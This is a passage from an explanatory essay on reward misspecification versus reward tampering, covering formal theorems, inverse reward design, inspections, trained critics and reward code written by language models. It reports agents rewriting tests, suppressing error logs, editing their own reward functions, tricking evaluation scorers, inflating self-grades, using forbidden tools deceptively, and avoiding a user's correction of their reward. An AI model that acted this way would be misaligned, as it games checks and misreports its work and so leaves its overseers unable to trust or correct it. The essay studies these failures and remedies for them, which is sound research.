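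Their main theorem shows that it is hard for a proxy to be safe in this sense. If the set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. Roughly, a set is open if we can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, without leaving the set. The set of all policies that give every action a nonzero probability is open.

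The three-room house shows why randomness matters. The proxy that omitted only the kitchen was safe there because the robot simply cleaned a room or didn't. Now let the robot choose at random, with each room still worth 1, and compare two plans:

- Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.
- Cleaning the whole house with probability 5/12, and otherwise nothing, averages 2 × 5/12 = 0.83 on the proxy and 3 × 5/12 = 1.25 on the true reward.

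The proxy prefers the attic, although the gamble is better on average.

The same method works more generally if we toss a weighted coin to choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Cleaning the attic is worth as much as a one-third chance of a clean house under the true reward, and a one-half chance under the proxy. If the coin gives any chance between these two, such as 5/12, tossing it is better than cleaning the attic under the true reward but worse under the proxy. A policy without memory can't toss a coin once and stick to the result, so Skalse and colleagues use a different argument for policies that depend only on the current state.

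Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that act almost without randomness, doesn't help, because both sets contain open sets. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if there is only a finite list of policies, then for any reward function there is another that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, yet can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, showing that it fails if the policies differ along only one line, as mixtures of the same two policies do.

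Calling a proxy "hackable" is a much weaker claim than it sounds. The definition treats both reward functions alike, so a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the plates dirty. Training a robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy actually produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Intention isn't part of this definition either.

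### Two tests

A definition that covers everything doesn't tell a designer what to repair. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering. It suggests that gaming calls for a more accurate reward model, while tampering may call for more secure software and hardware. We can turn this into two tests:

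- Would the failure remain if the reward process were physically secure, so that the agent couldn't alter it?
- Would a better measure of the goal remove the failure?

Two yeses indicate misspecification, and two noes indicate tampering.

| Case | Would it remain with a secure reward process? | Would a better measure remove it? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles for points | Yes | Yes, such as progress around the course | Misspecification |
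| Code passes weak tests but doesn't work | Yes | Yes, if someone can write better tests | Misspecification |
| The tomato-watering agent stands under the bucket | Yes, unless security covers the agent's view | Yes, such as a count of plants that really are watered | Borderline |
| The cleaning robot closes its eyes | Yes, unless security covers the camera | Yes, such as a reward that gives no credit for an image taken with closed eyes | Borderline |
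| An agent edits its stored score | No | No | Tampering |

The boat race is the easiest case. In the gridworld version, Çağatan and Zhao tried a better description of the goal, in the prompt rather than the reward. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its average on the hidden measure of progress rose from −9.06 to 21.96. This supports calling the failure a fault in the specification, but the choice of model also mattered, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction.

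When an agent's code passes its tests, whether the agent manipulated its reward depends on how it passed. The compiler that stored the right answers in a table didn't change the tests, so making them read-only would have made no difference. But agents can also rewrite the tests so that they always pass, or suppress the log that records errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists both as ways of exploiting the environment. Making the tests read-only would stop an agent from rewriting them, but making them more thorough wouldn't, because the agent could rewrite those too.

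Editing a score also works regardless of what the score measures. In the game *Super Mario World*, a player can run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so an agent could in theory give itself any score it liked, whether the game awarded points for coins or for speed.

Everitt and colleagues explain why a better reward function can help with false inputs but not with a replaced program. A reward function that takes the whole history into account could withhold reward from an agent that has blinded its camera, but not once the agent has replaced that function with another.

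### Closed eyes and covered messes

Input tampering is a borderline case that researchers classify differently. Leike and colleagues put both the boat race and the tomato world under reward gaming, but describe the tomato world as a slightly different form, in which the agent can modify its own observation. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, standing under the bucket in the tomato world is input tampering. But they exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper and later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming".

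The disagreement is about where the reward process begins. If it consists only of the program that counts healthy-looking plants, the bucket is one more situation that the program scores incorrectly, but if it also includes the agent's view of the plants, the agent has interfered with it. Neither boundary is obviously wrong. The robot that closes its eyes fits the second description well, because it stops its own sensor from working. But the reward is also at fault, because the mopping robot had no reason to close its eyes once its reward used a correct model of the camera.

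Covering a mess with a cloth is harder to classify. The camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it, so securing the camera wouldn't help. By the two tests, this is misspecification. But Everitt and colleagues would count a picture placed in front of the camera as input tampering, because it breaks the link between the image and the features that matter for the task, and the cloth breaks that link too. The physical security test therefore counts fewer cases as tampering than their definition does. The two also disagree about an agent that redirects an error message to win approval, which is a case of deceptive inflation.

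An agent's incentive to tamper with inputs also depends on whether it uses those inputs itself. A robot that closes its eyes to fool its reward function can't see where it is going, so it bumps into furniture. If the reward came from a separate camera that the robot could reach, it could cover that camera and still see. Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. A separate camera is therefore an improvement only if the robot can't reach it.

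People are even harder to secure than cameras. If their approval trains the reward function, an agent that manipulates them is tampering with the feedback. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the intended task is to show people useful content, these systems already tamper with their reward. We could equally say that likes are a poor measure of usefulness. Computer security would not remove the incentive to upset people, but a better measure might.

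### One problem or two?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats inadequate reward functions and reward manipulation as a single problem. Its examples include the boat race, a robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. In each case, the agent observes a reward that differs from the true one. A corruption function C turns the true reward in each state into the observed reward. In the boat's lagoon, C turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward. In the shower, it turns any true reward into the maximum.

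They then prove that an agent can't solve the problem in general. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any true reward function and any corruption are possible. For every world with true reward r(s), there is a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − r(s) and a different corruption produces the same observations, so the agent can't tell which world it is in. If its behaviour earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the mirror world. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes, but it can't rule out that the reward for baking is the corrupt one.

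The theorem measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the world in advance. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The result is bleak because the theorem allows every kind of corruption, so the observed reward carries no information about the true one. But it shows why an agent may be unable to tell a faulty score from a broken sensor. Both can produce the same stream of numbers, as when a bucket produces the same reward as a sprinkler.

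Wang and colleagues also unite the two under what they call the proxy gap, the difference between the true reward and the proxy. They see flattery, padded answers and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit it. In their scheme, exploitation escalates from surface features, such as answer length, to the environment that runs the evaluation.

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering, provided the state recorded its effects. For example, if the state included the contents of the memory that stores the score, the function could heavily penalise any unauthorised change. But this only works if the agent can't change the function that assigns the penalty, so a secure process has to prevent that.

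Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, accept that wireheading is a subset of reward hacking but argue that the solutions differ fundamentally. Their position seems the most useful. Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and Marcus Hutter worked on both the 2017 paper that unites the problems and the 2019 paper that separates them, so the two approaches don't come from opposing groups of researchers. A single theory is useful for studying what an agent can learn from its rewards, but a designer repairing a system needs to know which part is at fault.

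### How a partial measure makes tampering pay

The two faults can also make each other worse. If nobody can observe the goal directly, the reward has to depend on a signal that the agent may be able to influence. A partial measure can also undervalue honest work, which gives the agent more to gain from falsifying the signal.

Africa and Ting prove a simple version of this. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action always makes the observed reward 1, in every state and at no cost. Honest actions earn at most r on average, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, an agent that tampers at every step earns

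1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering earns at least 1 − r more, so it is always the better choice for the agent.

Suppose a permanent stain on the office floor sometimes looks like a mess. A robot that keeps the office clean earns an average reward of 0.9 a minute, while one that covers its lens earns 1. This flaw in the measure makes tampering worth an extra 0.1 a minute. If collisions caused by blindness reduce the robot's reward by 0.2 a minute, it earns more by continuing to clean.

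A more complete measure can increase the incentive to tamper. If the designer adds a sensor for dirt under the furniture, the robot may earn only 0.6 by cleaning, because it can't reach all of that dirt. If blinding both sensors still reduces its reward by 0.2, it now earns 0.8 by blinding them. Improving the measure without securing it may therefore lead a robot that used to neglect hidden dirt to tamper with its sensors instead.

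Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In another, the models also graded their own work, but their grades didn't affect the reward. In the third, their grades set the reward. When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, quality was about 0.20.

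Some of the grade inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, and by about 0.92 when they did. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so an agent can do the task and manipulate the score at the same time. But the researchers gave the models control of their reward, so the experiment shows how training leads models to exploit control they already have. It doesn't show whether an agent would find a way to gain that control.

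Experiments by Denison and colleagues in 2024 come closer to that. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but neither retraining the models not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. Such a series of tasks may not arise naturally, according to the review, but the result suggests that practice in exploiting bad measures can carry over to tampering.

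Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports a case outside such experiments. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation tried to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

### Remedies and responsibility

Preventing an agent from manipulating its reward function can leave the designer's mistakes in place or even protect them from correction. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that judge every plan by their current reward function. Such an agent has no reason to switch to a more generous function, because it judges the switch by the current one. In the game of rocks and diamonds, it doesn't set both rewards to +1. But the current function wrongly rewards collecting rocks. If the agent foresees that a correction would change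 its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

The agent behaves better if it plans as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds. This works only because the user knows what the right function is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods against tampering don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

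Locking down a reward process carries a similar risk. If nobody can change the scoring program, the agent can't tamper with it, but its owner can't correct it either. In the boat race, a fully protected score would still have rewarded going in circles. A designer therefore has to stop the agent from changing the reward process while still allowing authorised people to change it.

The distinction also affects who should put things right. If a secure reward process favours the wrong behaviour, the people who chose or approved the measure have to change it, but if an agent edits its score, the people who control its access have to explain how it could. These may be the same people, and input tampering usually involves both questions. In the robot's case, relying on a single camera was one mistake and leaving it within the robot's reach was another. The hospital that used predicted cost as a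 measure of need couldn't have blamed tampering, since the software did what its makers had built it to do.

In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. The agent can therefore tamper with its reward without meaning to do anything wrong. It may have found the action by trial and error.

Good behaviour is no better evidence of what an agent understands. Çağatan and Zhao tested models on a gridworld in which an agent may be shut down on its way to a goal and can press a button to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on the hidden measure, which favours agents that don't resist shutdown. But the model had mistaken the shutdown cell for an object to collect. After it entered the cell and stopped moving, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

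## What can designers do about it?

Designers can treat the reward they write as evidence of what they want, revise it while the agent works, check results more thoroughly, or have a language model write the reward. Each remedy works only if the designer knows something more about the goal or the environment.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

Alice's robot drives into lava because it treats her reward function as a complete definition of what she wants. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the robot treats the function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes she chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the design environment, and works out which true rewards would have made that choice a good one.

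The method describes each run of the robot by its features, such as the number of steps on grass. The reward for a run is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight. Let w̃ be the weights Alice writes, w the weights of the true reward, and M̃ the design environment. A robot that follows w̃ in M̃ produces average features φ̃, which are worth w · φ̃ by the true reward. The likelihood that Alice writes w̃ is

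P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights she could have written, each with the features it would produce. The number β measures how reliably she picks a good proxy. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the true weights is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief before it received the reward function.

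Suppose the robot can reach its target in M̃ by crossing grass or by taking a dirt path, which gives 2 less reward before any penalty for grass. The true penalty for crossing the grass is either 5 or 0, with equal prior probability. Alice chooses between two proxies, one for each route, and picks the proxy that leads to the dirt path. With β at 1, she would do this 95% of the time if the penalty were 5 and 12% of the time if it were 0. The probability of a penalty of 5 therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

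The robot learns nothing comparable about lava if M̃ contains none. Every route then has a lava count of 0, so the lava weight is multiplied by 0 in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and it has no effect on the likelihood. If the lava weight is independent of the others in the prior, the robot's belief about it does not change, even if Alice wrote down a weight for lava, because any other lava weight would have led to the same behaviour in M̃.

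The calculation needs a lot of computing power because Z(w) depends on how the robot would behave under every proxy Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour in M̃, and infers a reward from those.

### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a small grid world called Lavaland. The design environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test environment was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper measured how many runs entered lava for robots that took the proxy reward literally and for robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning.

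In two versions, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain. One only added lava to the test. The other used the two sensors that agree in the design environment but disagree about lava. The cautious robot drove to a target that both sensors recognised.

The other two versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version calculated the reward directly from the numbers, using a linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples of these terrains. The other used a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then based the reward on the label.

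The cautious robots entered lava substantially less often than the literal ones. The results with the linear formula were much like those with a lava feature. The classifier made the task much harder for both kinds of robot, because it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

In these tests, the sensor readings for lava always differed from those for safe terrain. If lava had produced the same 50 numbers as dirt, the robot would have been no more uncertain about lava than about dirt. So the method only helps a designer who forgot about something if the robot's sensors can distinguish it.

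The designer also has to supply the design environment, a plausible range of weights, and features that can represent the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot's features were the terrain's red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting would represent the true reward well. They also model designers' mistakes as independent of one another, but in the Hungry Thirsty study, many participants shared the same mistaken idea of how rewards work.

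### Why uncertainty isn't enough

A robot that is unsure about lava still has to decide whether to cross it. Suppose it can reach the target by crossing one cell of lava or by taking a detour that lowers its reward by 4. Its belief about the lava weight is still the prior, under which every value from −10 to 10 is equally likely.

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights. The average lava weight is 0, so crossing scores 0 on average and the detour scores −4. The robot therefore acts exactly as if it had been given a proxy that ignores lava and had taken it literally.

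A robot that plans for the worst case chooses the route that does best under the least favourable weights it considers possible. It takes the detour, because crossing could score −10. Both robots have the same belief, so uncertainty protects a robot here only if it also plans cautiously.

The prior can supply some of that caution. If the lava weight is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 0, its average is −5, and the robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour too. Amodei and colleagues suggested a prior of this kind in 2016. They reasoned that the environment is already fairly good by our standards, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. A designer who uses such a prior must know that this is true where the robot will work.

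Worst-case planning also depends on what the robot compares each route with. Suppose it scores each route relative to crossing the lava. Crossing then scores 0, and the detour scores between −14 and 6. The detour has the lower worst case, so the robot crosses the lava, although the routes haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points in Lavaland, and the average features of a run in the design environment worked best. They think this is because the two environments are similar, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

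### The price of caution

Crossing the lava is worse than the detour only if the lava's weight is below −4, which has a probability of 30%. The worst-case robot accepts a loss of 4 every time to avoid that possibility. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it would also avoid a pot of gold that nobody had mentioned, because it considers only how bad an unfamiliar thing might be. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls a similar problem "blindness to success".

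A designer can choose a milder form of caution. One of Liampas's planners takes the average reward and subtracts a multiple of its variance, which measures how spread out the possible values are. The variance of the lava weight is about 33, so this planner takes the detour if the multiple is above 0.12. Neither the reward function nor the belief determines the multiple, so the designer has to decide how much reward to give up for safety.

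Sometimes nobody can list the features that matter. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* plans for the worst case without such a list. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under that policy. The agent then prepares for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. Its gain in true reward over the reference policy is at least

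r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²).

P is the agent's gain in proxy reward. The formula measures both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, is 0 if the two policies visit the same situations equally often, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose r is 0.6 and P is 1. If D is 1.25, the agent is certain to gain at least 0.2 in true reward. If D is 2, the formula gives −0.2, so true reward could fall even though the proxy rises by the same amount as before. Like the weaker agent in Goldilocks' Law, an agent trained this way does best to stay near behaviour that people already know.

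The guarantee doesn't cover situations the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be there. The designer also has to know r, which is hard when the true reward is hidden. The researchers tried several values of r for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. They used 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for blood glucose, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

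They also worried that planning against every correlated reward would make the agent too cautious, so they tried a version that considered only weightings of known features. It did best when the feature list was right, but its performance declined when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

### Asking the designer

A robot can do better by asking about an uncertain reward than by always taking the risk or always avoiding it. If the robot could learn the lava weight before choosing a route, it would cross when the weight was above −4 and otherwise take the detour. Its average score would be 0.9, compared with 0 for always crossing and −4 for always taking the detour.

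*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes asking the designer to choose between reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In testing, the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover, so she adds a penalty for layovers. It then picks the $7 non-stop flight she wants, so she stops adjusting the reward function. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

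Inverse reward design can't correct this on its own, because the $7 flight was the best choice in testing regardless of what Alice thought of overnight flights. The program therefore offers her two reward functions that ignore layovers. The first would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the second an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but when she picks the second, the program can infer that she dislikes flying overnight.

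In tests with simulated designers, asking designers to make a series of small choices led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did, after as few as five questions. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't reveal the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. Alice's assistant could ask about overnight flights only because the test data included some.

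Designers can take more into account by working with more environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and combined the results by the same kind of inference. In two user studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than finding a single reward for all the environments. In new environments, the combined rewards also led to behaviour that fell short of the best possible true reward by 69.8% less.

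The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid-world study, the researchers showed 30 people recruited online the route that the true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it, so the participants could see the desired behaviour, which a real designer might not know. The method would also need one of the environments to contain lava.

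*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for environments in which the current proxy would do badly and shows them to the designer. It might find a lava field that Alice had not thought of, but only if the environments it searches include one. Liampas instead gathers environments that the robot encounters in use and asks about them in batches, so the questions can include lava even if nobody foresaw it. By then the robot has already encountered the lava, so it needs to plan cautiously until someone has answered.

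### Revising the reward as the agent works

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the unbounded losses arise when an agent optimises one incomplete proxy forever. They also study a designer who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

This alone guarantees nothing, because the agent might destroy a huge amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in something measured before the designer can react. The only way to rule out a loss is to switch the agent off immediately, which also rules out any benefit.

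Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy leads to steady improvement under further conditions:

- The agent is efficient, so it reduces unmeasured attributes only to free resources for measured ones.
- At each update, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and values them as the designer does. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it takes up.
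- The agent changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.
- The agent doesn't prevent the designer from changing the proxy or switching it off.

Their content recommendation system illustrates this. Revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. Because the limit applies to the sum of the squares, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s), which is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. A proxy that covers revenue and engagement is a good choice at first, and utility can rise from 16 to 20.

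At that point all four attributes equal 5 and have the same sensitivity, so the designer should stop. If the designer waits until revenue and engagement reach 6, diversity and well-being will have fallen to about 3.7 and utility to 19.5. Diversity and well-being will then have the higher sensitivity, so they should replace revenue and engagement in the proxy.

In other problems, improvement may stall before utility reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the system reaches the best state if the designer always includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and the agent leaves all others unchanged. They consider the last requirement difficult because the agent would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

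The designer in this model sees the whole state at every update. To notice that well-being has become more important than revenue, the designer needs to know roughly how well the community is doing, which is the hardest attribute to measure. Updating therefore helps when someone can check an attribute occasionally but can't score it continuously. It doesn't help when nobody ever checks the attribute, as with dirt behind a cabinet that is never moved.

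### Caps, extra rewards and inspections

Amodei and colleagues proposed several remedies for reward hacking, including capping the reward, combining several rewards, and using expensive evaluation sparingly. The mopping robot, with the same office and camera as before, provides a simple test of all three. In the table, the ceiling camera and the inspector always judge correctly whether the office is clean.

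| How the designer computes the reward | Robot closes its eyes and does nothing | Robot looks, and mops only if it sees a mess |
|---|---|---|
| From the robot's camera | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| From the robot's camera, capped at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average of five rewards from the robot's camera and one from a ceiling camera | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lower of the rewards from the robot's camera and the ceiling camera | 0.50 | 0.86 |
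| From an inspection on 40% of runs, and otherwise from the robot's camera | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Capping the reward can discourage strategies with a small chance of an enormous reward, but as Amodei and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes. A robot with its eyes closed gets only the reward it would get for seeing a clean office. Lowering the cap to 0.8 would give both plans the same score, and no cap would put the honest plan ahead. To set the cap, the designer would also have to know how much reward good work can earn.

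Using several rewards also fails if they all depend on the robot's camera. Adding a ceiling camera that the robot can't reach fixes this if the designer uses the lower of the two rewards, but averaging can dilute the ceiling camera's signal. Closing its eyes earns the robot the highest average reward once its own camera supplies more than four times as many rewards as the ceiling camera. The designer needs to know that the rewards won't all go wrong together. In the language model experiment in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a group of reward models improved true reward over the reference policy only to a limited extent.

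Inspections deter the robot from closing its eyes if they are frequent enough and the robot can't predict them. Here, inspecting more than 20% of runs is enough. If the inspector also subtracts 5 from the reward whenever the robot had its eyes closed and left a mess, inspecting a little over 3% is enough.

Amodei and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, in which the agent uses the few careful evaluations to learn when an easily measured signal predicts the real result. If an inspector checked the office after some runs in which the robot closed its eyes, the robot would learn that the office is clean only half the time when it sees no mess that way. It would also have less reason to hide a mess under a rug, because the user's satisfied glance would then be a poor predictor of the inspector's verdict. This works only if the inspector looks under the rug and the designer knows what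 a careful inspection involves. The evaluations wouldn't help if nobody could recognise success even after hours of checking.

### Training a critic to find what the evaluator missed

Amodei and colleagues also suggested turning the reward function into an agent that searches for behaviour that scores highly but that a person would rate badly. More recently, Li and colleagues reported results from a similar method. Their critic monitors the agent and earns reward when a separate verifier accepts its reports of deception. The critic trains alongside the agent, so it can adapt when the agent finds new ways to deceive.

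In one test, agents searched for answers to questions and could use a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent built on Qwen3-8B used the tool almost every time. An untrained critic reduced tool use to 24.8%, and the agent answered 37.6% of questions correctly without the tool. With a trained critic, the agent never used the tool and answered 47.4% correctly. A weaker critic with three billion parameters did about as well once trained.

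Fixed critics were unreliable in other tests. An untrained critic still allowed forbidden tool use on 97.3% of questions when the agent was the smaller Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues also found that deception could fall early in training under a fixed monitor and then rise sharply. Once a deceptive answer escaped detection, training reinforced it.

The method depends on the verifier's accuracy. The proof that it leads to honest behaviour assumes the verifier's errors are too small to make a false report score better than a correct one. One of the verifier's checks was a simple text search to confirm that the evidence a critic quoted appeared in the record. When the researchers removed this check, the verifier approved about half of the false reports, and the agent went back to using the tool almost every time.

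A critic can report only what the record contains. The record included the use of the forbidden tool, and it would include the robot closing its eyes if the system logged camera commands, but it would not include a mess that no sensor registered. The designer has to know which behaviour to forbid and make sure the system records it. Modelling evaluators' beliefs, by contrast, requires knowing what those beliefs are.

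### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write and revise reward code much faster than a person. In 2023 a system called Eureka used one to write several reward functions for a simulated robot. It trained a policy on each, kept the best function and used the language model to revise it based on the numerical results. To choose the best function, a system like this needs a measure of success that it can apply to every policy.

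In *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an expert normally provides the measure of success. A user describes the task in words, and the expert writes a program that tests for success. GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, and the expert's program determines which is best. If the user asks for a humanoid robot to stand up, for example, the program might check only that its torso is above a certain height.

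Heng and colleagues warn that the user and the expert may want different things. They use a second language model to reconcile the user's description with the expert's success program. That model can also write the success program for a new task, using a program from another task as an example. This removes the need for an expert on each task, but the measure of success depends on how a language model interprets the user's description.

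A success program can also be too lenient. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, and pushing it to a goal while maintaining contact. With a reward written by Eureka, the humanoid threw the package, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

Lee and colleagues' system divides the instruction into steps. GPT-5 watches videos of each trained policy, scores every step and rewrites the reward code to correct what went wrong. When the humanoid leaned its torso against the package, for instance, the system changed the reward so that pushing counted only while both hands touched the package. An alignment score out of 1 measures how well behaviour follows the instruction. The humanoid was already delivering the package every time when its score was 0.30. By the last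 round the score had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

On four humanoid tasks, the new system's alignment score averaged 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards. Its success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's but far above the 0.08 for human-written ones. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two automated systems' alignment scores were much closer, at 0.95 and 0.87.

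Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores by rating five videos of each policy. This is better than letting GPT-5 grade its own work, but both models judged from video and could miss the same things. Video can hide problems such as the dangerous force the robot applied to a patient's arm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that watching behaviour catches faults that a success test misses, but weaker evidence that people would approve of the result.

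Lee and colleagues also found that the alignment score rose from 0.46 to 0.84 when the system wrote eight reward functions per round instead of one. But a wider search also gives the system more chances to find a reward whose faults the judge can't detect. In one of their tests, Li and colleagues had a language model judge deception, and its verdicts agreed with human judgements on 93.3% of 480 samples. Designers who use a model to judge rewards need a similar comparison, with people who can check more than the video shows.
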